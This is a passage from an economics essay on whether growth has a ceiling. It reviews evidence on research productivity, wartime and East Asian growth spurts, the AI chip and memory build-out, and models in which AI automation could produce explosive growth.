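Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas in the economy as a whole from growth, so their national result could mean that researchers have fewer ideas or that each idea raises productivity less. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations by using patents as a measure of ideas. They matched patents to the records of all American private firms with employees from 1977 onwards.

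Patents per dollar of research spending rose over the period, as did frequently cited and "breakthrough" patents per dollar. Many of the earlier studies that found a decline in patents covered only large listed companies or manufacturers, whose share of patents has shrunk. Fort and colleagues also found that a 10 percent increase in a given firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. The part of firms' growth that their own patents don't explain did decline, especially after 2002, possibly because firms now benefit less from each other's inventions.

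The study weakens the claim that researchers are running out of things to invent, although patents leave out many ideas and firms may patent more for legal reasons. Fort and colleagues also cite a model by Ekerdt and Wu in which average research productivity falls because a growing research sector recruits people who are less suited to it. That fall would end when recruitment levelled off. The American economy still gets much less TFP growth per researcher than it did in the 1930s, but both results make it less certain that the cause is a shrinking supply of undiscovered ideas.

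### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon argues that American TFP has not slowed, and that economists see a slowdown because they expect TFP to grow by a constant percentage each year, when it grows by a constant amount. If we set TFP to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. In the first year that was a 2.45 percent increase. After forty years TFP had roughly doubled, so the same amount was an increase of about 1.2 percent.

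Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have only seen TFP data from 1947 to 1983. One makes the usual assumption that TFP grows by a constant percentage each year, and the other assumes it grows by a constant amount. Both assumptions fit those data about equally well, but the constant amount predicts TFP from 1984 to 2019 much better. Philippon repeats the comparison for 23 countries with data from 1890 onwards. Constant amounts predict better in every country, and the constant-percentage forecasts have errors 30 to 60 percent larger over ten years.

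In the additive model, incomes keep rising even as percentage growth fades. Firms respond to better technology by adding capital, so output per worker rises by larger amounts over time. For the years around 2010, the model implies an annual gain of about $1,560 per full-time worker.

In their 2026 follow-up with Philippon, Jones and colleagues report that the additive model of productivity growth is better supported even when they start by assuming it is unlikely, and that professional forecasters' predictions fit it too. A later, more cautious version of the paper limits the phrase "strong evidence" to the United States and describes growth as "conditionally additive". A participant in an online *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises a critique which found that, in a fair comparison, exponential growth fits longer periods better, and that the straight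 line's better fit to recent data has more to do with assumptions about random errors. Fort and colleagues think the rising return to firms' research is also indirect evidence against linear growth in ideas.

The breaks in the straight line matter more for the question of a ceiling than the line itself. If we extend the post-war line backwards, TFP reaches zero in about 1906, which is impossible, so the amount added each year must have been smaller earlier. It rose around 1930, when factories and homes had adopted electricity on a large scale. Growth by constant amounts therefore describes the periods between major new technologies and does not limit how large the next jump could be. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses Philippon's results this way. It predicts that AI will raise the yearly amount, perhaps dramatically, but calls sustained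 growth of 30 percent a year doubtful.

### The argument that growth has peaked

Vinding draws a stronger conclusion from the slowdown by measuring it in doublings of output. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1965, while its annual growth rate has fallen from almost 6 percent to about 3 percent. In earlier history, three doublings had always left the economy growing clearly faster. The three between 600 BCE and 1715, for instance, led up to the Industrial Revolution. Vinding calls the recent decline unprecedented and infers that the fastest growth may already be in the past.

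Sixty years is a tiny part of economic history, but the three doublings in that time are a fifth of all those since 10,000 BCE in Roodman's estimates. Measured in doublings, the gap between recent growth and Roodman's accelerating curve is hard to dismiss as a brief interruption.

Vinding adds that many technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors and pumps turn about 90 percent of the energy they use into useful work, the best solar panels convert more than 40 percent of sunlight, and signals already travel close to the speed of light. Computers have outperformed people at calculation for decades and have taken over a growing share of research and design, while world economic growth has fallen. Vinding sees this as a reason to doubt that further automation will speed growth up.

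Vinding regards each of these observations as weak evidence and relies on their combined weight, but they are not independent. If engineers had no large improvements left to make in motors and solar panels, we would expect slower growth, so the two observations may be the same evidence counted twice. The historical comparison also has a small sample. Roodman's figures contain about twelve doublings between 10,000 BCE and 1965, or only four separate runs of three, and the estimates for the earliest are little more than guesses.

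A limit on one technology limits growth only if other technologies can't take over. Nobody can make a 90 percent efficient motor twice as efficient, but factories can make more motors, and engineers can find new uses for them. For this reason, one of Vinding's examples is already out of date, that the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had fallen behind its earlier trend since about 2013. Companies have since bought so many chips that American AI computing was more than tripling every year in 2024 and 2025, by Korinek and McKelvey's estimate.

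### Other causes of the slowdown

In Roodman's figures, slower population growth directly accounts for about half a percentage point of the decline in world growth after 1973, or a third of the total. The effect is likely to increase as societies age. The McKinsey Global Institute expects the number of people in work worldwide to peak around 2050, and the number was already falling in Germany, Italy and Japan when it made the forecast.

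The other two thirds of the decline is slower growth in output per person, and much of that is probably the end of catch-up in Europe and Japan. France grew fast while it was adopting technology that American firms already used, and its growth per person fell by two thirds after 1973. American growth per person changed much less. China's later catch-up would also explain why O'Neill finds slightly faster world growth in the 2000s and 2010s than in the two decades before. A peak that came from many countries catching up at once is a poor guide to how fast the frontier can grow. Catch-up doesn't explain the slowdown in American TFP, because the United States had no leader to catch up with.

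The shift from manufacturing to services explains little of the productivity slowdown since 2007, though it may have mattered in the twentieth century. Such a shift can slow average growth even if growth within each sector stays the same. If output per hour grows by 3 percent a year in factories and 1 percent in services, the average is about 2 percent when each employs half the workforce, and 1.5 percent when services employ three quarters. This effect depends on productivity growing faster in manufacturing than in services. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that output per hour in American manufacturing grew by only 0.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 0.3 percent after that, much more slowly than in business as a whole. The two series use somewhat different methods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

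Official statistics miss some improvements in quality, but they also did in the 1950s, so mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the errors have grown. The errors would also have to affect a large part of the economy. If an industry made up 2% of output, correcting an error as large as the one in the telecommunications price index would add less than 0.05 percentage points to total growth, whereas growth in output per hour fell by more than one percentage point after 1973.

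Population and the end of catch-up growth can therefore account for much of the slowdown in the world economy, while the slowdown at the frontier has more to do with progress becoming harder. Neither slowdown is evidence of a law that limits growth to 2 or 3 percent.

### When a slowdown would mean a ceiling

A slowdown shows that the inputs an economy now uses yield less growth than they used to. It shows a ceiling only if nothing that grows faster can replace those inputs. In the research formula, the growth rate depends on β and on how quickly the number of researchers rises. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues concerns β and doesn't establish how fast the number of researchers could grow. That number grew slowly in the past because researchers were people.

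Vinding notes that the number of industrial robots in use has grown by roughly 12 percent a year, and doubts that machines would multiply much faster in future. If machines could do the work of researchers and their number grew at this rate, then with λ at 1 and β at 3, TFP would grow by 4 percent a year, almost three times its post-war average in the United States. If the number of machines grew by 30 percent a year, TFP would grow by 10 percent. If researchers duplicated so much of one another's work that λ was only a half, these figures would fall to 2 and 5 percent. Growth speeds up in all these cases even though ideas become harder to find. Open Philanthropy makes the related argument that AI could restore the feedback from output to researchers that drove acceleration before 1880.

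The Foundation for American Innovation objects that such calculations assume a constant β. Bloom and colleagues estimated β from data in which research grew by about 4 percent a year, and the return to research might fall towards zero if the number of researchers rose far more quickly. For instance, adding researchers doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a month to run. β could also rise as technologies approached physical limits, and if it rose without bound, no number of researchers could keep TFP growing. The historical data can't exclude either possibility, because they include no period in which research grew by 30 percent a year for decades.

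## The fastest expansions on record

Countries have grown by close to 10 percent a year for two or three decades, but only while catching up with richer ones. The United States grew faster than that for a few years during the Second World War, having started with millions of unemployed workers. Single industries have doubled their output every year. All these expansions relied on human workers, so the labour limit is at least as high as the rates they reached in their circumstances. How much higher it could be depends on what slowed these expansions down.

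### Catch-up in East Asia

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, use a division of each country's growth since 1950 into periods of at least eight years, with breaks where the growth rate clearly changed. These are the periods of fastest growth in output per person for the four best-known cases, in percent a year:

| Economy | Period | Growth | Growth in the next period |
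|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959 to 1970 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| South Korea | 1962 to 1982 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| South Korea | 1982 to 1991 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Taiwan | 1962 to 1994 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| China | 1977 to 1991 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| China | 1991 to 2010 | 8.6 | data end in 2010 |

Population growth added roughly another percentage point in Japan in the 1960s and in China after 1991, bringing growth in total output close to 10 percent. Taiwan's output per person rose more than eightfold in 32 years, and China's rose more than thirteenfold in 33. Pritchett and Summers think China's run of growth above 6 percent per person may be the longest in human history.

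These countries could buy machines based on decades of other people's research, and they had many farm workers who could move to factories. They also invested heavily. Japan and South Korea each invested more than a third of their output at the height of their booms, and China has invested more than 40 percent in most years since 2004. The United States usually invests about a fifth.

High investment raises growth most when a country has little capital. Suppose a country's capital is worth twice its yearly output, 5 percent of that capital wears out each year, and the country invests 40 percent of its output. New investment then equals 20 percent of existing capital, so the capital stock grows by 15 percent a year. Once capital is worth four times yearly output, the same rate of investment makes it grow by only 5 percent a year. Investing 20 percent of output at that point would only replace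 what wore out.

The gap in income limits how long catch-up can last. A country that starts with an eighth of the frontier's output per person and grows 7 percentage points faster than the frontier will reach it in about thirty years, or sooner if it grows even faster.

### How soon fast growth fades

Most periods of fast growth are much shorter than Taiwan's or China's. Pritchett and Summers list 28 periods in which output per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median length was nine years, just above the eight-year minimum their method allows. Of the 21 that had ended by 2010, only two were followed by faster growth, in South Korea in 1982 and in China in 1991. Median growth in the period that followed was 2.1 percent, about the world average.

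More generally, a country's growth in one decade is a poor predictor of its growth in the next. Pritchett and Summers find that differences in growth between countries in one decade explain only 6 to 13 percent of the differences in the following decade. If a country grows 5 percentage points faster than average in one decade, the best guess is that it will grow about 1.5 points faster in the next. Booms persist somewhat more than slumps, but large countries have not sustained fast growth any better than small ones.

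Catching up with the frontier can't fully explain why these booms ended. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan slowed after they had become much richer, but Ecuador, Gabon and Jordan were still far behind the frontier when their booms ended, and their output per person then fell. Pritchett and Summers estimate that a country's growth rate mattered much more than its income to its chance of a marked slowdown. A country with China's 2011 income but an average growth rate had a 4.5 percent chance of one around any given year. The chance was 5.7 percent if its income rose to $20,000 per person, and 14.4 percent if it instead had both China's income and China's growth rate.

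Part of this is a selection effect. A list of record growers will include countries that had a run of luck, such as an oil boom, which tends not to last. The 28 periods are therefore a good guide to how long fast growth usually lasts, but not to how long it could last under the best conditions.

China's output per person grew by 9.7 percent a year in the 2000s. In one of their forecasts, Pritchett and Summers predicted that this would fall to about 5 percent a year between 2013 and 2023. According to China's official statistics, total output grew by about 6 percent a year in that decade, much closer to the forecast than to the earlier pace.

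### American mobilisation, 1939 to 1944

The United States had no richer country to copy in 1939, so catch-up can't explain its wartime growth. Output grew 92 percent from 1939 to 1944, or 14 percent a year, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025). Growth peaked at 19 percent in 1942 and fell to 8 percent by 1944.

The American wartime expansion started from a low base. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* (Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt) puts unemployment at around 17 percent at the end of the 1930s and notes that many factories were working far below capacity, so the first large government orders were easy to fill. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* (1996) reports that the number of unemployed fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to fewer than 0.7 million in 1944. It argues that there was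 no production "miracle", since industrial production rose by 45 percent from 1941 to 1944, compared with 38 percent from 1921 to 1924, during a peacetime recovery from a slump.

The growth didn't continue after the war either. Output fell 12 percent in 1946 and only passed its 1944 level in 1951. From 1929, the last year before the Depression took hold, to 1951, growth averaged 3.7 percent a year.

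Even the wartime figures are uncertain, because much of the output consisted of weapons that had no market price. In *War Production in 1944* (1945), the War Production Board estimated that total output rose by 22 percent from 1941 to 1944 after adjusting for prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis now estimates 50 percent for the same period. The older figures imply that prices rose by 36 percent, when price controls made true inflation hard to see. In an article for the Independent Institute, the economist Robert Higgs argues that the modern figures are implausible because they show growth unlike any before or since, in years when the armed forces were taking millions of men out of civilian work.

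The choice of prices also affects whether Americans' measured productivity rose. The War Production Board counted 25 percent more people at work or in uniform in 1944 than in 1941. Output per person rose by about a fifth according to the modern output figures but fell slightly according to the Board's own, even though people were working longer hours.

### Weapons, steel and clothing

Weapons production grew extremely fast. The US War Production Board valued munitions at fixed unit costs and found that output rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942, $56.4 billion in 1943 and $61.3 billion in 1944. Output almost quadrupled in 1942 but grew by only 9 percent in 1944. Harrison (1989), in *A volume index of the total munitions output of the United Kingdom*, estimates that British munitions output also quadrupled in the first eighteen months of the war.

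American industries that supplied the weapon makers grew much more slowly than the weapon makers themselves, as the output indexes collected by Losman and colleagues show (1939 = 100):

| Industry | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 630 | 1,842 | 2,805 |
| Explosives and ammunition | 424 | 3,803 | 2,033 |
| Shipbuilding | 375 | 1,815 | 1,710 |
| Aluminium | 189 | 561 | 474 |
| Steel | 171 | 202 | 197 |
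| Food products | 118 | 134 | 141 |
| Clothing | 112 | 100 | 95 |

Aircraft output nearly doubled every year for five years, while steel output doubled once. Aircraft makers could grow this fast because they started small and could draw materials and workers from other uses. A maker of burial vaults switched to bombs, and a refrigerator company made machine guns. The war's share of national output rose from less than 2 percent in 1939 to about 40 percent in 1944. Such a shift can happen only once, because war industries that already account for 40 percent of output can grow to at most two and a half times their size by taking over everything else.

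Building the factories also used materials that existing plants could have turned into weapons, such as steel for tanks. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, the country spent about $2 billion on factory construction in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, and accepted that this would reduce current weapons production.

Meanwhile, the main shortage kept changing. In 1940 the country was short of factories and machine tools. As the tools arrived, factories could use more metal than the mills could make, and when the metal came, there weren't enough bearings, valves and small motors. The War Production Board concluded that "the history of war production is the history of the breaking of bottlenecks." In the first twenty months after the United States entered the war, more items missed their production schedules than met them. By 1944 there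 were mostly enough metals and factories, and the main shortage was of workers with the right skills in the right places, since 11.4 million people were in the armed forces. Managers and planners had broken each of the earlier bottlenecks within a year or two, but they had no comparable way to produce more workers.

### What the war did to productivity

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, finds that wartime experience made American manufacturing less efficient, contrary to what many historians have thought. Field compares 1941 with 1948 to avoid wartime prices. Only about 5 percent of American military spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

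Field's estimate follows the usual calculation:

growth of TFP = growth of output - 0.3 × growth of capital - 0.7 × growth of labour

Manufacturing capital, including government-built plants, grew by 6.75 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. This alone should have raised output by about 2 percent a year. But output grew by less than the growth in inputs implied, so total factor productivity (TFP) fell by 1.4 percent a year, after rising by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that TFP fell faster during the war itself, by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, though he regards year-to-year wartime estimates as less certain.

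Field blames sudden changes in what factories had to make. Shortages interrupted production, and firms hoarded materials. Workers became faster at making each product, but much of what they learned was useless once the military wanted a different one. Field gives the example of a bomber plant that stops making B-24s, replaces its machine tools, and starts on the larger B-29. The cost of a B-29 is very high at first and then falls steadily, as the cost of a B-24 did before it. Productivity rises during each production run, yet the plant might be no more productive at the end than at the start. Whether it is depends on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much, but no private buyer had to decide whether it was worth that price.

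*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) provides the best evidence on the other side. Using archival records of aircraft production, Ilzetzki finds that plants became more productive when government orders surged, mainly if they were already close to capacity. They improved their methods, handed work to outside firms and reduced absenteeism. Ilzetzki measured productivity on individual production lines, so this can be true even if Field is right about manufacturing as a whole. Plants can get better at making a given product under pressure, but the economy loses part of that gain if it keeps changing products.

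Both findings point to the same difficulty with very fast growth. The economy would have to keep changing what it made, as its factories built new kinds of machines and its shortages moved from one material to another. Such changes made wartime America less efficient, which it could tolerate because it had so many idle workers to call on.

### Britain, large companies and robots

Britain led the Industrial Revolution, but it pulled ahead of the rest of the world much more slowly than wartime aircraft makers pulled ahead of the rest of the economy. According to Forethought, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during industrialisation. In Maddison's estimates, the United Kingdom's share roughly tripled, from 2.9 percent in 1700 to 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9.0 percent in 1870. An eightfold rise requires starting from about 1.1 percent in 1500, more than two centuries before the Industrial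 Revolution.

Britain achieved this by growing only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the world as a whole, and 1.1 points faster from 1820 to 1870. Its share began to fall after 1870, as other countries, some with more people and land, adopted the same technologies. The British case is evidence that a country can increase its share of the world economy several times over with a small growth advantage, if it keeps that advantage for generations. It is not an example of a country pulling far ahead within a decade or two.

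Companies can grow far faster than countries, but extreme growth becomes less likely as they get larger. *Scaling Behaviour in the Growth of Companies* (Stanley, Amaral and colleagues, 1996) examined listed American manufacturers from 1975 to 1991. The spread of their yearly growth rates was proportional to sales raised to the power of about -0.15, so it was about a third as wide among companies with a thousand times the sales. Very large companies therefore doubled or collapsed much less often than small ones. One likely reason is that a large company consists of many businesses whose good and bad years partly cancel out. Another is that a large company needs its suppliers to grow too, while a firm with ten employees can double by hiring ten people, with little effect on the labour market.

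Arithmetic also limits how long any one industry can keep doubling. If an industry makes up 1 percent of an economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3 percent, it will produce more than half of all output after seven years. Before then, either the industry slows or the whole economy grows at a rate never seen before.

Industrial robots matter here because machines that build machines are central to the idea of much faster growth. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. This is consistent with Vinding's figure of 12 percent a year and only slightly faster than the average growth of China's whole economy during its boom. Robots are a small part of the world's machinery, so a shortage of materials probably did not limit their growth. More likely, the available robots could do only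 a limited range of jobs more cheaply than people. If so, the figure mainly measures how fast demand has grown for machines with narrow abilities, and it would be a poor guide to the growth of machines that could do most physical work.

### The AI build-out and the memory shortage

AI data centre construction is the fastest large expansion now under way. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing more than doubled each year in 2024 and 2025, and that the physical amount of computing more than tripled. This is faster than aircraft production grew during the war, and the conditions are similar in one respect: chip buyers started with a small share of their suppliers' output and could take more by outbidding other customers.

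They have now taken so much of the supply of memory chips that other industries are shrinking. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders absorb about half of the available capacity for making memory chips. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than the year before, and shipments of phones and personal computers each to fall by about 14 percent. It expects cheap phones to be hit hardest, with manufacturers shipping about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

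If AI already uses about half of all memory, AI companies could only double their supply by outbidding every other customer. If their need for memory grew as fast as American AI computing did in 2024 and 2025, they would use up the extra supply in a little over seven months. After that, AI computing could grow only as fast as chipmakers added memory capacity or engineers found ways to do the same computing with less memory.

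## Models in which machines replace labour

Growth theorists explain the slow growth of rich economies by the fact that an economy can build more machines but not more workers. American planners faced this limit during the Second World War, when they could relieve a shortage of steel or machine tools by building new plants but could not relieve a shortage of workers the same way. If machines could do everything workers do, the limit would disappear, and most standard growth models would allow much faster growth. The rate would depend heavily on how cheaply machines could produce more machines.

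### Production with human workers

The usual starting point is the production function

Y = A K^α L^(1-α)

where Y is yearly output, A is TFP, K is capital, L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1, often put at about a third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, because the country could copy every factory along with its staff. Doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26 percent, because the number of workers stays the same.

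Capital grows by what the economy invests, less what wears out:

growth rate of K = sY/K - d

Here s is the share of output invested and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. If a country has a constant workforce, α is a third, TFP grows by 1 percent a year, s is 20 percent and d is 5 percent, its growth settles at 1.5 percent a year, with capital worth about three times yearly output.

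Suppose the country then doubles its investment to 40 percent of output. At first, capital grows by 8 percent a year and output by 3.7 percent. But because capital is growing faster than output, each year's investment adds a smaller percentage to the capital stock, and growth gradually falls back to 1.5 percent. The country ends up producing about 41 percent more than it otherwise would have, but only better technology or more workers can keep its output growing.

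This production function may even overstate how useful machines are. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour, to exactly 1. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites evidence that the real value is no higher than 1. If it is lower, extra machines without extra workers add even less than in the example.

### Production without workers

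If machines can do every job, K includes the workforce, and the production function becomes

Y = AK

A is now the yearly output from each unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Twice as much capital now produces twice as much output, however much there is already, so

growth rate of K = sA - d

In the example country, capital is worth about three times yearly output, which makes A about 0.325. If automation left that figure unchanged and the country still invested 20 percent of its output, capital would grow by 1.5 percent a year, exactly as before. But investing 40 percent would now raise growth to 8 percent permanently, and any increase in A would raise it further. These are the growth rates of capital, in percent a year, when 5 percent wears out:

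| Yearly output per unit of capital (A) | 20 percent of output invested | 40 percent of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 15 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 75 |

If technology keeps improving at a steady pace, A keeps rising and so does the growth rate, which makes growth superexponential, although output stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough as the machines' owners get richer to stop this acceleration, because the return on saving keeps rising too.

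Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines unaided, but making consumer goods takes both people and machines. Industry in such an economy could grow quickly, and much faster than living standards. If the stock of machines grew by 30 percent a year and capital's share in producing consumer goods were a third, consumption would grow by 10 percent a year.

Natural resources slow this process down. Trammell and Korinek assume that their supply is fixed and that their share of production is 5 percent, slightly more than today, with machines making up the other 95 percent. In the long run, output then grows at the growth rate of TFP divided by the resource share. If TFP grows by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital's share is a third and labour makes up the rest.

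If the example country started with its old ratio of output to capital and invested 20 percent of its output, growth would still take more than a century to reach 10 percent a year. It could reach that rate sooner only if the country invested much more, technology improved faster, or automation raised the output from each unit of capital, which it would do if machine workers were cheap.

### The price of a machine worker

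Hanson made an early estimate in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). In his model, machines first take over the tasks where they have the greatest advantage and eventually do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson put at 40 percent a year. The high growth rate therefore comes largely from his assumption about how fast computers improve. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a later estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which would lower the 40 percent to about 32 percent.

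Erdil and Besiroglu do their own calculation without any improvement in technology. They use the production function above with labour's exponent at 0.7 and capital's at 0.3, but let the economy buy digital workers as well as equipment. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of the computing that does one person's work. They take an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second and combine it with the hardware prices of 2023, which gives a cost of about $15,000. At that price, investing 20 percent of output is enough for growth of 30 percent. No machine has to do research for this result, and delays of a few years in building the machines reduce the growth rate only slightly.

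The result is very sensitive to the price of a digital worker, c, because growth is proportional to c to the power of -0.7. Workers that cost ten times as much would give growth of about 6 percent a year, and workers at a tenth of the price would give about 150 percent. The price depends on the brain's computing power, estimates of which are uncertain by at least a factor of ten. The $15,000 price also excludes robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of a typical industrial robot at around $100,000, and if every digital worker needed one, growth would be about 7 percent a year until robots became cheaper.

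The model also applies the production function far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the average American worker has about $420,000 of capital. If investors divided their money between digital workers and equipment to maximise growth, each digital worker would have only about $6,400 of capital. That might be enough to write software, but it is hardly enough to run a steelworks.

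Firms could automate long before machine workers became this cheap. Trammell and Korinek analyse a model, inspired by Hanson's, in which firms build a robot when it earns more than the same money spent on equipment. As people accumulate equipment, wages rise until robots are worth buying, even if the robots never improve. With American levels of capital and an α of a third, a machine that could do all of a worker's tasks would be worth building at any price below about $850,000. But in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, machine workers at that price would give growth of only about 2 percent a year, so an economy could automate completely and still grow slowly for a long time.

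### Adding automated research

Automated research can make growth accelerate even when research in each field gets harder. Erdil and Besiroglu use a version of Bloom and colleagues' estimate in which 10 percent more research eventually raises American total factor productivity (TFP) by about 3.2 percent.

Suppose output rises by 10 percent, and the economy uses the gain to buy 10 percent more machines and research. If machines do all the work, the extra machines raise output by another 10 percent and the research adds 3.2 percent. Each round of growth is then larger than the last, so growth accelerates. If people still do much of the production, the extra machines raise output by only about 3.3 percent. With the research, the total is 6.5 percent, so each round is smaller than the last and growth fades.

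In general, growth accelerates if

r + λ/β > 1

where r is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more of everything it can make, and λ/β is the response of technology to research. With λ/β at 0.32, r only needs to exceed 0.68. A country that automated all production could therefore have accelerating growth even if natural resources accounted for almost a third of its output.

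Automating research alone would not be enough for the economy as a whole, because it leaves r at about a third on Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise long-run TFP growth from about a third of population growth to about half. There could still be a large temporary surge in growth. They estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months.

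Automated research might also respond better to investment than human research, because a laboratory can copy its best AI researcher, whereas a growing profession has to recruit less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that λ/β would be about 0.6 without this decline in ability, just short of the two thirds needed. But some research depends on experiments that must be done in sequence, and some on experience that comes only from producing and selling things. Firms may also invest less in an invention if they expect a rival's AI to make it obsolete within months.

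Davidson compared many such models in 2021 and found that most gave explosive growth once capital could replace labour easily enough. Several did so without automated research, but Davidson thought that 30 percent growth would in practice require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use. Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would lead to such growth at more than one in three, and the chance that this would happen by 2100 at more than 10 percent.

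### Research that helps other research

An average for the whole economy can hide much stronger feedback between particular industries. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes superexponential if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the rate at which ideas become harder to find.

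In a simplified example with two industries, automating a small share of the work in one of them can make progress accelerate. Suppose AI does all software research, and 10 percent more effective computing (the product of better chips and better software) eventually makes software 8 percent more efficient. On its own, this feedback fades. If AI also does 5 percent of the work in chip research, the same 10 percent increase in effective computing adds about 0.5 percent to chip research. In Bloom and colleagues' estimates, chips improve by about 5 percent for each 1 percent of extra research, so they become 2.5 percent better. The total gain in effective computing is then 10.5 percent, which exceeds the initial 10 percent, so progress accelerates. The feedback is stronger if better technology also raises output and some of that output buys more chips.

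Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. In it, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, at which growth in the model becomes infinite. The six years begin only when software research is fully automated, so they are not a forecast of when growth will explode. They report that tasks machines can't yet do would not prevent a singularity if automation advanced fast enough. In a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say the boost to the wider economy depends on companies and others deploying AI throughout it.

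Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, an earlier, informal analysis, gives rough odds of about 50 percent that software research alone could sustain accelerating AI progress, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. But chip production also depends most on building factories, and the memory shortage shows how soon that can become the constraint.

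Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a stricter condition for software. In the model, the number of chips and human researchers is fixed, and AI has to do more research with the same computing while also becoming able to do a larger share of research tasks. If only its efficiency improves, the fixed number of human researchers limits progress on the tasks AI can't do. If only its range improves, the same computing has to cover more tasks.

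AI progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both AI's efficiency and the limit set by the tasks humans still do. Tadepalli estimates these returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the limit, and each must exceed 1. Both figures are very uncertain, especially because published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Davidson and colleagues' simulation therefore starts from a demanding assumption, that software research is fully automated. Both conditions concern the pace of AI research, so meeting them would not establish that the output of the whole economy would accelerate.

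### Automation that depends on data

Most of these models assume that AI can do the necessary tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) instead derive the spread of automation from the data firms collect as they work. For example, a company that automates legal work produces records that can train better legal AI, and some of those records may help with related tasks.

Farboodi and colleagues find that when the amount of capital is fixed, automation can spread quickly at first but always slows down. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For example, if the share fell in inverse proportion to time and reached 20 percent after ten years, it would take another ten years to reach 10 percent and twenty more to reach 5 percent.

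Automation goes further when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because firms then have to keep doing the tasks for which AI has little data, and doing them produces more of it. If tasks are easy to substitute, firms can concentrate on those that AI already does well, and some of the others may never be automated unless data from one task helps automate another.

The result changes when the economy can also build more capital. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, even if capital wears out quickly and additional data helps less and less. Data improves the machines and extends what they can do, and in the model it never wears out. So Farboodi and colleagues don't need to assume full automation at the start to get explosive growth. But they assume that enough data could eventually make capital productive at any task, and their result doesn't show how many years that would take.

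### Objections about speed

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, unreliable AI, and people's preference for goods and services provided by other people. Four of them directly concern how fast an automated economy could grow.

The most serious objection may be that growth would run into something the economy can't produce quickly, or at all. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth sped up about thirtyfold after farming began, before slow population growth started to hold it back. From this single case, they derive a 40 percent chance that another such obstacle would appear before growth sped up tenfold. They then lower that estimate, partly because land and sunlight would allow output to grow at least a hundredfold. They judge it "unlikely" that this objection would prevent explosive growth.

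Room for a hundredfold increase would allow between seventeen and eighteen years of growth at 30 percent a year, but that doesn't mean anyone could build machines that fast. On that point, Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years. They consider a further doubling plausible with AI's help. But China was catching up with richer economies, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast an economy at the frontier could grow.

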